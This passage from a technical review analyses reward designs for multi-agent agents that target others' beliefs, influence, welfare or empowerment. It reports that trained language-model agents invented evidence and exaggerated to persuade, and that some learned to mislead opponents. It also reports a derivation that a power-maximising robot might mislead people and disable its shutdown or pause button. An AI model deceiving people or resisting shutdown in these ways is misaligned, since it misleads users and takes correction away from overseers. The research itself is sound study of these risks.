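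There is also an equilibrium in which B would infer nothing from a mended fence, so nobody has a reason to mend one.

### Why average esteem cannot rise

B's average belief is 0.5 in every row of the table because it has to be. Before B sees what A does, B's expectation of its own later belief must equal its present belief. This follows from the definition of conditional probability. If m stands for anything B might observe, then

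$$\sum_m P(m)\,P(\text{good}\mid m) = \sum_m P(\text{good and } m) = P(\text{good})$$

At λ = 1, five buyers in six mend the fence. B's belief is 0.6 about each of them and 0 about the sixth, so the average is 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5, the same as B's initial belief. Good buyers have gained 0.1 each, and bad buyers have lost 0.1 on average. When observers are rational, competition for esteem can only move it from some agents to others, so what agents give up to compete adds no esteem overall. The competition may have other benefits, since B has a mended fence and, below λ = 1.2, a better idea of whom to trust.

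The rule applies to average belief, but average behaviour can still change. Suppose B trades only with buyers who are at least 60% likely to be good. Without good deeds, B trades with nobody. At λ = 1, B trades with five buyers in six, although its average belief is the same. An agent rewarded for B's trades could therefore gain on average from exchanging signals even when an agent rewarded for B's esteem could not.

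The rule also assumes that B knows how often each type acts. If two in three bad buyers mend fences but B believes that only good buyers do, B's average belief that a buyer is good rises by 0.33 to 0.83, entirely because of B's mistake. An agent that maximises esteem can make systematic gains only from errors of this kind, so training it on that objective rewards it for finding them.

An agent rewarded for others' true beliefs, however, can earn that reward even from perfectly rational listeners by informing them, because evidence tends to favour the truth. In the grain test, A knows that the grain is sound and expects C's probability of "sound" to rise from 0.5 to 0.745. Had the grain been damp, the test would have lowered this probability to 0.255 on average. The two changes cancel out, so the rule holds, but in both cases C's belief in whatever is true rises by an average of 0.245. It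 therefore matters a great deal whether a designer rewards belief in a fixed claim, such as "A is good", or in whichever claim is correct.

### Language models that earn reward for true beliefs

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) sets the truth as the target for what others believe. It trains language models to play a text version of *Among Us*, a game in which one of five players is secretly an imposter. The four crewmates do tasks in a small grid of rooms while the imposter tries to kill them. When someone reports a body, each living player sends two short messages, and then they vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish their tasks.

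Winning is a poor guide to which messages helped, since a crewmate can say something useful and still lose. Sarkar and colleagues therefore had the program survey the living crewmates before the discussion and after each message. The survey records the probability with which each of them would vote for each player. A crewmate's reward for speaking is

$$r_t = B_t - B_{t'}, \qquad B_t = \sum_k \pi^k(q \mid \tau^k_t)$$

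Here q is the true imposter, τ^k is everything crewmate k has seen and heard, π^k is the probability that k would vote for the imposter, and t' is the time of the previous survey. If a message raises three crewmates' probabilities from 0.3 to 0.5 each, its sender earns 0.6. The program computes this reward using the imposter's identity, which the speaker doesn't know. It also reads the listeners' beliefs directly, so training doesn't rely on Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's assumption that beliefs are private.

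To train the crewmates to listen as well, a separate signal penalised each one by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true imposter. The imposters trained on the speaking reward with its sign reversed, so their reward rose when crewmates became less likely to vote for them.

The untrained models won less than 20% of games. Training only on the result of the game helped considerably, but the crewmates still voted almost at random. Adding the listening signal brought another large improvement, and models trained with the full method won twice as often as those trained on results alone. The speaking reward added relatively little because, as Sarkar and colleagues explain, the models already shared their suspicions once they had learned to listen. The experiment is therefore better evidence for teaching agents to form accurate beliefs than for rewarding them for changing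 what others believe.

In those comparisons, the imposter did not adapt. When imposters and crewmates trained against each other over several rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the run. The imposters learned to talk like crewmates and to accuse somebody else. This is what the theory predicts for rational listeners. Any message from an imposter that gives information about its role raises their belief in the truth on average, so the best it can do is to sound like everybody else. An imposter can do better only if listeners make mistakes, and some did. Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support whatever others claimed.

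### True conclusions from invented evidence

The crewmates learned to name suspects and to report relevant facts, such as who was leaving the room with the body. But they also made up evidence and said whatever was most likely to convince the others. Sarkar and colleagues consider this behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game. They are unsure whether it occurs because their small models recall events badly or whether larger models would do it too.

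The reward gives the crewmates no reason to avoid false reports, because it depends on whether listeners reach the right conclusion. A false report that leads them there earns as much as a true one.

The form of the reward may also encourage exaggeration. Suppose three traders are suspected of stealing grain, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be guilty. The speaker is 60% sure that one of them, X, did it and gives the other two 20% each. The table compares an honest report, which leads the listener to share the speaker's view, with a made-up story that makes the listener certain of X's guilt.

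| | Honest report | Made-up story |
|---|---|---|
| Listener's belief in X's guilt | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Expected belief in the true culprit | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Expected reward, if it counts probability | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Expected reward, if it counts the logarithm of probability | 0.15 | Unboundedly negative |

Under the speaking reward that Sarkar and colleagues used, exaggeration earns two and a half times as much as honesty if the listener believes the story. A logarithmic reward, which the listening signal already uses, would remove this advantage because it penalises false certainty very severely. The speaker would then do best to convey exactly the confidence it has. However, an invented story that produced the right degree of confidence would still earn as much as a true one.

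Another problem arose when all the crewmates learned together. In some runs they learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, which was always the imposter. They won nearly every game this way in the first round of training without exchanging any evidence, but the convention would have failed against an imposter that knew of it. Sarkar and colleagues kept one crewmate's policy fixed so that the others could not rely on such a convention.

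### Predicting beliefs without a preferred outcome

An objective can refer to beliefs without favouring any particular one. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) rewarded agents for predicting what others believe. Each agent learns a set of explicit beliefs about its surroundings by comparison with the truth, and also predicts the other agents' beliefs. Its bonus is the negative of its average prediction error, so the highest possible bonus is zero, for perfect predictions.

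An agent can earn more from such a bonus by getting better at reading others or by making their beliefs easier to predict, and Oguntola and colleagues intend it to do both. With this bonus, A could watch C more closely or tell C the truth about the grain. But if C believes everything it hears, a lie would make C's belief just as predictable.

They tested the bonus in a game where two cooperating agents and an adversary move around two landmarks, one of which is the target. The cooperating agents try to get near the target and keep the adversary away from it. The adversary has to work out from their movements which landmark is the target. The table gives average rewards over five runs, where higher is better.

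| Who had the bonus | Cooperating agents | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and no explicit beliefs | 1.89 | −15.32 |
| Nobody, but all had explicit beliefs | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| The cooperating agents | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| The adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Whichever side had the bonus did better, and the other side did worse. With the bonus, the cooperating agents sometimes swapped landmarks during a game, and the adversary moved more quickly and decisively. In this game, understanding what opponents believe helped the cooperating agents deceive the adversary and helped the adversary see through the deception. Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary because they come from a single simple environment. They did not test agents that learned to predict others' beliefs without being rewarded for it, so the benefit may come from the predictions and not from the bonus.

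### Separate rewards for reading and persuading

In the most recent work in this line, *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) reward the two skills separately. They trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on several games with hidden roles, including Werewolf, in which villagers try to vote out the wolves among them, and Avalon, in which players approve or reject teams for missions that hidden opponents want to sabotage. An agent receives a reading reward for inferring other players' roles correctly, and an influence reward when others' later votes or approvals move in the direction it intended. Like the bonus for influence over actions, the influence reward therefore measures belief only through action.

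Rewarding only the final result worked badly here too. In Werewolf, for example, the average reward peaked at 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. The reading reward worked much better. With it, one model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from about 0.55 to 0.78 accuracy at telling which side the players were on in Avalon.

The models also learned to influence others, even when the aim was to mislead. In one task, the model played a character who knows who the werewolf is and wants the others to vote for somebody innocent. The share of votes for its chosen victim rose by 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B but by only 2.1% for Qwen3-4B. In an Avalon task, the other players voted before and after hearing the model's message, which directly measured the message's effect. All five models became better at bringing about the intended decision.

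Persuasion could also backfire when an agent misunderstood the situation. Zhang and colleagues had untrained models play the villagers' side in Werewolf, with instructions to reason about hidden roles, to plan their influence on others, or to do both. Qwen3-4B won 21% of games without instructions, 12% when told only to plan its influence, 30% when told only to reason about roles, and 34% with both instructions. The drop to 12% would make sense if the model had become better at convincing other villagers of a wrong suspicion, although the other four models did slightly better with the influence instruction alone.

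When Zhang and colleagues combined the rewards and trained all the villagers together, the villagers' win rate in nine-player Werewolf rose from about 10% to over 95%. The trained villagers also won between 72% and 96% of games against wolves run by nine other models. Winning was not part of the main training reward, so this is good evidence that the rewards for reading and influence also helped the villagers win. But the wolves did not learn in response, so these figures don't measure how well the villagers would do against opponents trained to beat them. Sarkar and colleagues tested their crewmates against such opponents and report no significant drop in performance.

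Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The preprint describes one of its curves as a placeholder for an unfinished run. It also reports that invited evaluators preferred the trained villagers' play, rating it 2.52 out of 5 on average, against 1.43 for the untrained villagers. Yet one of its checks excludes games against the model Qwen3.7-Plus to avoid overlap between the evaluator and the opponent, which suggests that a language model supplied at least some of the ratings.

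Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward for persuasion may increase an agent's influence without making anyone's beliefs more accurate. They recommend checking whether the agent understands the situation, whether its message has the intended effect, and whether that effect serves an appropriate collective goal. The rules of Werewolf define each side's goal, but in the grain market a designer would have to decide how much B's and C's gains and losses should count.

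## Can an objective count whether others gain or lose?

When A spreads the rumour about damp grain, A gains 0.12 and B and C lose 0.35 each, but neither the influence bonus nor perceived impact includes their losses. A designer who wants A to keep quiet can add B's and C's losses to A's objective. To do this, the designer has to estimate how B and C fare, or at least what they are able to do, and decide how much weight to give each of them.

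### Adding the prospects of others to the reward

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, studied an agent that finishes its task before others use the same place. The agent earns its ordinary reward at every step. At the last step, it also receives a share of what the others can expect to earn from the state it leaves behind:

$$r(s,a,s') = \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s') \quad \text{if } s' \text{ ends the task}$$

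Here r_1 is the agent's own reward, and V is a value function, which gives the total reward someone can expect from a state onwards. The agent may not know who comes next or what they want, so it averages over several possible value functions, weighting each by its probability P(V). The weights α_1 and α_2 are called "caring coefficients". The agent is selfish if α_2 is 0 and ignores its own reward if α_1 is 0. A negative α_2 would make it spiteful, a misuse that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge.

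When everyone acts at the same time, the agent instead receives a share of the others' expected rewards at every step. In the grain market, B and C together lose 0.7 from the rumour, so A gives it up once the weight on their rewards exceeds about 0.17. (This leaves aside discounting and anything B later earns by selling to A.)

In one experiment, two agents in a workshop each had to build a box, and both needed the only key to the factory. The first agent learned with its own weight fixed at 1, while the second followed a fixed routine. The table gives their rewards, which are negative because each step subtracts 1.

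| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and saves the second 90, so a weight of 1/90 on the second agent's gain is enough to make the first return it. Above a weight of 1, the first agent gives up 8 to save the second 8, and their total stays the same. In another test, where the agents took turns, a large weight lowered their average reward because the first agent hauled extra materials to the factory, giving up a lot to help the next agent only a little.

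An agent could also protect others indirectly, by preserving its own ability to carry out future tasks. The 2022 version of *Be Considerate* compares the two approaches in a shared kitchen. Both agents learned to close the fridge so that the remaining food would keep. But the agent that considered only its own abilities did not disinfect the kitchen after using peanuts, so the next cook, who had an allergy, could not cook at all. This agent, which was tall, also put the salt on a shelf that a shorter cook took longer to reach. The considerate agent avoided both problems, but only because its designers had told it what the next cook valued. The experiments show what the objective does when this information is correct, but not how an agent would get it.

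An objective can combine several people's prospects by averaging them or in other ways. In one example, six agents want to play with the same doll, and the first must decide where to leave it. If it maximises the others' average prospects, it leaves the doll near the majority. If it considers only the worst-off agent, it shortens the longest walk to the doll. In a third version, the agent loses reward when it makes somebody worse off than at the start but gains nothing for improvements. Moving the doll would harm one of the six, so the agent leaves it where it found it. In the market, comparing with the start would also give A a reason to prevent losses it did not cause, such as B's grain going off.

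An agent that receives a share of others' losses only when it finishes may put off finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will not do this if every step gives it a negative reward, rewards are not discounted, and some policy is sure to finish.

### Paying an agent for the difference it makes

A designer with a whole team to train can start from a score for the group. The simplest method gives every agent that score as its reward, but in a large team an agent then struggles to tell whether its own action or somebody else's changed the score. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, look for private objectives that agree with the group's and are easier to achieve. One of these is the difference reward, which is the group's score minus what the score would have been without the agent:

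$$D_A(a) = G(a, a_{-A}) - G(\varnothing, a_{-A})$$

G is the group's score, a is A's action, a_{-A} stands for everyone else's actions, and ∅ for A's absence. If A switches from a to a′ while the others carry on as before, its reward changes by

$$\begin{aligned} D_A(a') - D_A(a) &= \big[G(a',a_{-A}) - G(\varnothing,a_{-A})\big] - \big[G(a,a_{-A}) - G(\varnothing,a_{-A})\big] \\ &= G(a',a_{-A}) - G(a,a_{-A}) \end{aligned}$$

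The score without A cancels out, because A's choice cannot affect it. Any switch that raises A's reward therefore raises the group's score by the same amount.

Suppose A and C each have a cart of grain to take to town. The short road is narrow, and x carts on it cost x³ in total, a rule that Wolpert and Tumer use for data packets on a shared link. One cart costs 1, and two cost 8, or 4 each. The long road costs 5. C is already on the short road.

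| A's route | Cost to A | Cost to A and C together | Cost without A | A's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short road | 4 | 8 | 1 | −7 |
| Long road | 5 | 6 | 1 | −5 |

If A considers only its own cost, it takes the short road. With the difference reward, it takes the long road, which lowers the group's cost by 2.

*Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* points out that the proof works for any comparison score that A's action cannot change. A designer can use the score without A, which gives the "wonderful life utility", or the average score over the actions A might have taken, which gives the "aristocrat utility". The choice affects how easily A learns. If the score is the sum of 100 agents' independent and equally variable contributions, 99% of the variation comes from the other agents, and subtracting the comparison score removes all of it. According to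 *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the wonderful life utility is usually far easier to learn from than the shared score.

A team can get stuck with a poor result even when each agent's objective agrees with the group's score. The proof holds the others' actions fixed, so it doesn't cover cases where agents must change their actions together. For example, if a gate opens only when A and B both push, neither gains by pushing alone, and both may stand idle forever.

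The method also needs a group score that everyone accepts. In the road example, A loses 5 instead of 4 so that C can benefit. A designer can require this of its own robots, but a trader might refuse. If the score is the sum of everyone's profits, A also earns a higher difference reward by ruining B whenever C gains more than B loses.

Another difficulty is that nobody observes the world without A. Suppose A rolls a boulder onto the road one evening and clears it away the next morning before anyone travels. If each day's score counts only that day's losses, and compares them with what would have happened had A done nothing that day, A is not penalised in the evening and is rewarded in the morning for removing its own boulder. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* deals with such delayed effects by also removing everything the agent has affected, as if it "had never existed", so A earns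 nothing from the boulder. But the longer A has been in the market, the harder it is to work out what the market would have been like without it.

The comparison can be difficult even over a single task. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains each collaborating agent on the joint score minus the score without that agent's contribution. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tested a similar method with agents that each cover one region of a scan, while another agent combines their text into a report. The clinical results were slightly worse than with a shared reward. Removing one agent's text gave the combining agent an unfamiliar kind of input, so the difference in score partly measured how well it handled that input.

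Evaluating each agent's absence also takes computation. According to *Look Back* (2026), a team of 60 needs 61 evaluations of the outcome per episode. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) avoids the extra simulations by using a learned estimate of the team's prospects and replacing the agent's action with a random one from its past. The agent's reward then depends on how much its action improves on its past behaviour, not on what its presence adds.

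### Counting what others are able to do

If A doesn't know what B and C want, it can try to leave them able to pursue many different goals. In another version of their method, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues reward an agent for the probability that the next agent can still start its task. In their test, the agent has to leave behind a key that five others might need. With a weight of 1, it drops the key in a nearby room that only two of them can enter. With a weight of 5, it walks to a room open to four, and with a weight of 25, to a common area open to all. Each of the five counts for a fifth of the weight, so at a weight of 5, giving the last person access adds only 1 to the agent's reward, too little to justify the extra walk.

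Attainable utility is a more general measure. It is the most that somebody could expect to earn from the present state s if they had the goal g:

$$V_g^*(s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_g(s_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

Here r_g is the reward for goal g, and π is the policy the person follows. A method called attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a set of other goals. To protect B, the designer would have to penalise the agent for changing B's ability instead.

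Empowerment requires no list of goals. It measures how much control somebody has over what happens next, as the largest possible mutual information between their actions and the state that follows:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(a; s' \mid s)$$

Here a is an action or a series of actions, s' is the later state, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing between actions. If B can reliably bring about any of four outcomes, B's empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. It is 0 if the same thing happens whatever B does.

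Attainable utility and empowerment can disagree. Suppose A always finds a buyer for B's grain, whatever B does. B's attainable utility for the goal of selling is as high as it can be, but B has no control over the sale. Empowerment would reflect that loss of control, but it also counts control that nobody wants. Being able to stack the sacks in four patterns gives B 2 bits, the same as being able to choose among four buyers. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues raise a similar objection to measures of this kind.

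More options can also leave everyone worse off. In an example used by Wolpert and Tumer, six drivers split evenly between two routes, and each has a delay of 83. A new road then connects the routes, giving each driver a third option. When they all look for the fastest route, the delay rises to 92 for each of them. An agent would therefore build the road if its objective counted the routes open to each driver, but not if it measured their delays.

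### Whose control does the agent increase?

Shah and colleagues, who compared empowerment with the influence bonus, let agents maximise either their own empowerment (the egoistic policy) or another agent's (the altruistic policy). Each agent treats the others' actions as noise that reduces its control over its own future. An altruistic agent tries to increase the other agent's control, rather than its own power over that agent.

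In the first experiment, an elastic cord joined the tips of two pendulums. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum, and its empowerment was its control over that pendulum's angle. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one swung upright and held the other down through the cord. Agents of similar strength could both get upright, but each usually had less control there than a dominant agent would. When the right-hand agent became altruistic, the left-hand one could swing upright in many cases where it had been too weak to do so alone.

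The second test used a flock in which each agent tended to turn the way its neighbours were going. When no agent maximised empowerment, the whole flock settled into one direction, and the agents gradually lost control over their own headings. When 125 egoistic agents each tried to keep that control, they split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100, Shah and colleagues had the other agents maximise the empowerment of a single leader. The leader moved against the flock while the rest lined up together, giving up their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's.

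These agents use approximations to calculate their actions from known equations of motion, and do not have to learn what another agent can do. But the flock shows that an altruistic objective with only one beneficiary can concentrate control in one agent.

### An objective that is averse to inequality

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a way to share out control among many people. Their robot doesn't try to guess what anyone wants. It considers a wide range of events that a person h might want, and estimates the probability V_h(g) that h could bring about each event g, allowing for human mistakes and for what everyone else is likely to do. It then adds up the squares of these probabilities:

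$$X_h = \sum_g V_h(g)^2, \qquad W_h = \log_2 X_h$$

W_h is the person's power in bits. Squaring the probabilities favours choices with reliable outcomes. Somebody who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2, or 1 bit of power. Somebody who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes, can get any of the four outcomes with probability 1/2, so their X is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits.

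The robot's reward in each state is

$$U = -\Big(\sum_h X_h^{-\xi}\Big)^{\eta}$$

where ξ sets the aversion to inequality between people, and η, slightly above 1 in their experiment, discourages trading one period's power for another's. With ξ at 1, the robot tries to keep the sum of 1/X_h small. Reducing B from two certain options to one raises B's term from 0.5 to 1. If C already has two options, C's term can fall by at most 0.5, however many more C receives. Heitzig and Potham conclude that no gain to another person can make up for taking away somebody's last choice between two options.

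This holds for one other person but not for several. Suppose B, C and a fourth trader have two options each. If the robot takes one from B and raises the others to eight each, B's term rises by 0.5 and the other two fall by 0.375 each, so the total falls by 0.25 and the robot gains. To protect B against the combined gains of n others, 2^ξ has to be at least n + 1, which requires a ξ of 3 for seven others and about 20 for a million. Protecting B in a large population would therefore take a far stronger aversion to inequality than the one Heitzig and Potham chose.

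The objective was tested in a small grid with one robot and one person behind a locked door. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Because the test included only one person, it could not show how the objective affects inequality between people.

Heitzig and Potham derive other behaviour from simplified cases. The robot would ask for confirmation before an irreversible action and limit the number of options it offers to avoid confusing people. But it might mislead people about one another's intentions if they could achieve more with false beliefs. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone, and might also disable a pause button if it rated its own help highly enough. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the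 approach.

### When helping one person disempowers another

A robot that helps one person may leave someone else with fewer options. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a five-by-five grid with an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal that moves whenever they reach it, and boxes may block their way. The paper tests two kinds of assistant that do not take the bystander into account. One maximises the user's empowerment, and the other infers the user's goal and helps the user reach it.

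Yang and colleagues measure the harm by comparing the bystander's empowerment over an episode with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 random layouts per row.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
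| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows, where the assistant had the most power. An assistant that pursued the user's goal often froze the bystander, probably because this stopped it from getting in the way. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment had less reason to do so, because its calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random whatever the assistant did. The lower rate may therefore depend on this simplification, and a more accurate forecast could restore the incentive to freeze the bystander.

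The percentages also depend on using a random assistant as the baseline. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant left it there. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander, even though the bystander was no worse off than with no assistant. But where freezing is possible, a random assistant sometimes freezes the bystander, which makes any assistant that rarely does so look better.

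The layouts are also not typical of shared spaces, because the program that generated them boxed the user in at the start to give the assistant something to do. The rates don't measure how much the bystanders lost. Still, these limitations don't easily explain the 96% rate, or the gap between it and the 27% rate with the same powers.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of the 110 layouts they used, the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more reward and the user less. The assistant gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues see no objective way to choose the weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know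 what each of them can do.

Weights are even harder to set when the objective counts welfare, because people's rewards may be on different scales. In an example from *Be Considerate*, a gardener loses 20 whenever somebody walks through the garden, which lies on the shortest path to an exit. An agent that gives the gardener a weight of 1 walks round the garden. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too. A gardener with a weight of 1 and a stated loss of 200 would get the same fence, so anyone who can exaggerate their losses can get protection that leaves others worse off. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by counting only the probability of reaching each goal, which lies between 0 and 1 for everybody. But then a goal that somebody barely cares about counts as much as one their livelihood depends on.

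## How does this differ from maximising an ordinary reward?

Researchers who study learning agents often assume that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examine this assumption, known as the reward hypothesis, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. If it is right, perceived impact, influence and the welfare of others are just different things a designer can put into the reward.

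RepNet seems to fit this view. Maoujoud and Rens give it a value equation of the same form as in an ordinary Markov decision process, and the match is exact if we count A's estimates of its peers' habits and opinions as part of the state. In this larger state, each of A's actions has one fixed perceived impact. The next state of the world also determines A's next estimates, because A revises them by fixed formulas, so A's forecast of the world gives a probability for every larger state that could follow. An ordinary decision process requires only these impacts and probabilities. A therefore never has to randomise, because at least one action always has the highest value.

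The same step turns a partially observable process into an ordinary one by using the agent's belief about the world as the state. In both cases the result describes the agent's plan, and the world may behave differently.

Ordinary reward maximisers also influence their peers whenever it pays, so seeing A work on B's opinion tells us little about A's objective.

### Influence as a means or an end

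Suppose agent A can buy grain quietly, for a reward of 1.0, or bid for it in public, for a reward of 0.9. The public bid changes what agents B and C do, which earns A an influence bonus of 0.3. If the bonus has a weight of 0.5, the public bid is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.05, so A chooses it and gives up 0.1 of its ordinary reward to influence B and C. It would do the same at any weight above one third.

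An ordinary maximiser bids in public only if the later reactions of B and C bring it enough reward to make up for the lost 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit that arrives two steps later has to be at least 0.12. Once B and C behave as A would like, further influence brings no more reward, so the ordinary maximiser stops giving up reward for it, while the agent with the bonus continues to do so.

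The two agents may act alike for a long time, but they act differently on the last day of the market. No later benefit is possible then, so the ordinary maximiser buys quietly. The agent with the bonus still bids in public if B and C will react before the market closes. By this test a RepNet agent is an ordinary maximiser, because with one step left it chooses the action with the best direct effect on itself.

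Abel and colleagues draw on an older distinction between reward that defines the task and reward that serves as "bread crumbs" to help the agent learn the task. Jaques and colleagues introduced the influence bonus to help agents learn to coordinate, which sounds like the second kind. But they gradually increased its weight during training, so the trained agents were still pursuing influence for its own sake. A designer who wanted only a learning aid could reduce the weight to zero before training ends.

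### When the reward depends on the agent's own habits

The influence bonus for an action depends on how often A takes it, so unlike an ordinary reward, it isn't fixed for each state and action.

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, describe an agent's behaviour by the share of its time d(s, a) that it spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. Up to a constant factor, an ordinary agent's expected return is

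$$J = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d(s,a)$$

This sum is linear in d, so an agent that divides its time between two policies earns a weighted average of what they earn. That average can't exceed what the better policy earns alone, so some deterministic policy is always optimal.

The average influence bonus, by contrast, can favour a mix of actions over any single one. In the earlier example, where B accepts with probability 0.9 after X and 0.1 after Y, A earns 0.368 per step by splitting evenly between X and Y, and nothing by always doing the same thing. No fixed rewards for X and Y can make the even split the only best choice, because A should always take the action with the higher reward, and if the rewards are equal, all policies are equally good.

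Zahavy and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for the broader class of goals that minimise a convex function of d or, equivalently, maximise a concave one. Their example is entropy, which is highest when the agent spreads its time evenly. They don't discuss influence over peers, but their argument also applies to the average influence bonus as long as B's way of responding stays fixed, because the bonus is then concave in A's behaviour. The argument doesn't apply to every use of mutual information. Zahavy and colleagues note that another well-known method, which trains one agent in several skills that an observer can tell apart, maximises a convex function, so it falls outside their framework.

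As the paper's title suggests, however, an ordinary learning algorithm can still reach these goals if its reward changes during training. A second algorithm sets the reward according to how the agent has behaved. If A has always done X, the reward is 0 for X and 1.76 for Y, so A switches to Y. After one round of each, A's average behaviour is an even split, and the reward is 0.368 for both X and Y. The solution is this average rather than the last policy A tried.

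A short calculation shows that the influence bonus already works this way. The bonus for an action is the rate at which mutual information rises as A takes that action more often, up to a constant that doesn't affect A's choices. One of Zahavy and colleagues' methods would give A exactly this reward. The influence objective therefore doesn't need a new kind of learning algorithm, though a fixed table of rewards couldn't replace it. *Convex Markov Games* (2024) extends the idea to games where every player can have this kind of objective. The ordinary Markov game is the special case where all the payoffs are linear.

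### Rewarding a convention

Abel and colleagues found a different limit, which applies even to agents that never randomise and affects anyone who wants to reward communication itself. Suppose A can knock once or twice on C's door to report whether B's grain is sound or damp. A could knock once for "sound" and twice for "damp", or the reverse, and the designer would be happy with either convention. The other two policies, always knocking once and always knocking twice, are useless.

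Write V(1, 2) for the value to A of knocking once for sound grain and twice for damp, and so on. Since knocking does not affect the grain, the value of each policy is the sum of a part for sound grain and a part for damp grain, and so

$$V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2)$$

Each side contains the same four parts in a different order, so the two conventions can't both be worth more than the two useless policies, whatever rewards the designer chooses. The designer can use a fixed reward to ask for one particular convention, but not for "either convention, as long as the knocks mean something".

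Abel and colleagues give an example with this structure, in which an agent must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. In another, an agent on a grid may pick any direction but must keep moving in it. They prove that such cases exist for three ways of specifying a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, and as a ranking of sequences of states and actions. They also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, no reward could express some of these sets, and the share that rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies became more varied.

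The 2021 work by Abel and colleagues doesn't establish in general which tasks a reward cannot express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) points out that the 2021 work gives counterexamples rather than necessary and sufficient conditions. For any single finite environment, though, Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

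This assumes that the reward depends only on the present state and action. If the state also records which convention C has learned, a fixed reward for the matching knock is enough. Similarly, if the state recorded A's past choices and the influence bonus compared each act with that record, the bonus could become a fixed number for each larger state. Whether an objective counts as an ordinary reward depends partly on how much we choose to include in the state. This dependence is also the weak point of the argument that RepNet is nothing new.

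### Could an agent raise its score by fooling itself?

RepNet's larger state includes A's own estimates, and perceived impact depends directly on them. If A came to think better of B's habits, A would score higher even if B had not changed. The question is whether A can plan for this to happen.

In a partially observable process, it can't. The agent's forecast of what it will observe comes from the same belief that the observation will revise. If b is the present belief, b′ the belief after taking action a and observing o, and T the transition probability, then

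$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid b,a)\, b'(s') = \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

The left side is the average of the agent's possible later beliefs, and the right side is what it already predicts. This is the rule on expected beliefs from the discussion of esteem, applied to the agent's own beliefs. Information can still be valuable because it leads to better choices, but the agent can't expect to become more optimistic.

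The next step is an inference from RepNet's equations, not a result that Maoujoud and Rens report. For A's estimate of B's habits, the same guarantee requires A to forecast the next state from that estimate:

$$P(s') = \sum_{a'} AD(B,s)(a')\; T(B,s,a',s',r_B)$$

It also requires A to update the estimate by Bayes' rule without smoothing. RepNet ensures neither, because it smooths the estimate and forecasts B's answer from A's reputation instead of from B's habits.

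In the earlier example, the probability of acceptance was 25% based on A's estimate of B's habits, but 90% based on A's reputation. The table shows what A expects to think after B answers, assuming B has only two possible actions.

| Source of A's forecast | Forecast of acceptance | Estimate after acceptance | Estimate after refusal | Average later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's habits, no smoothing | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
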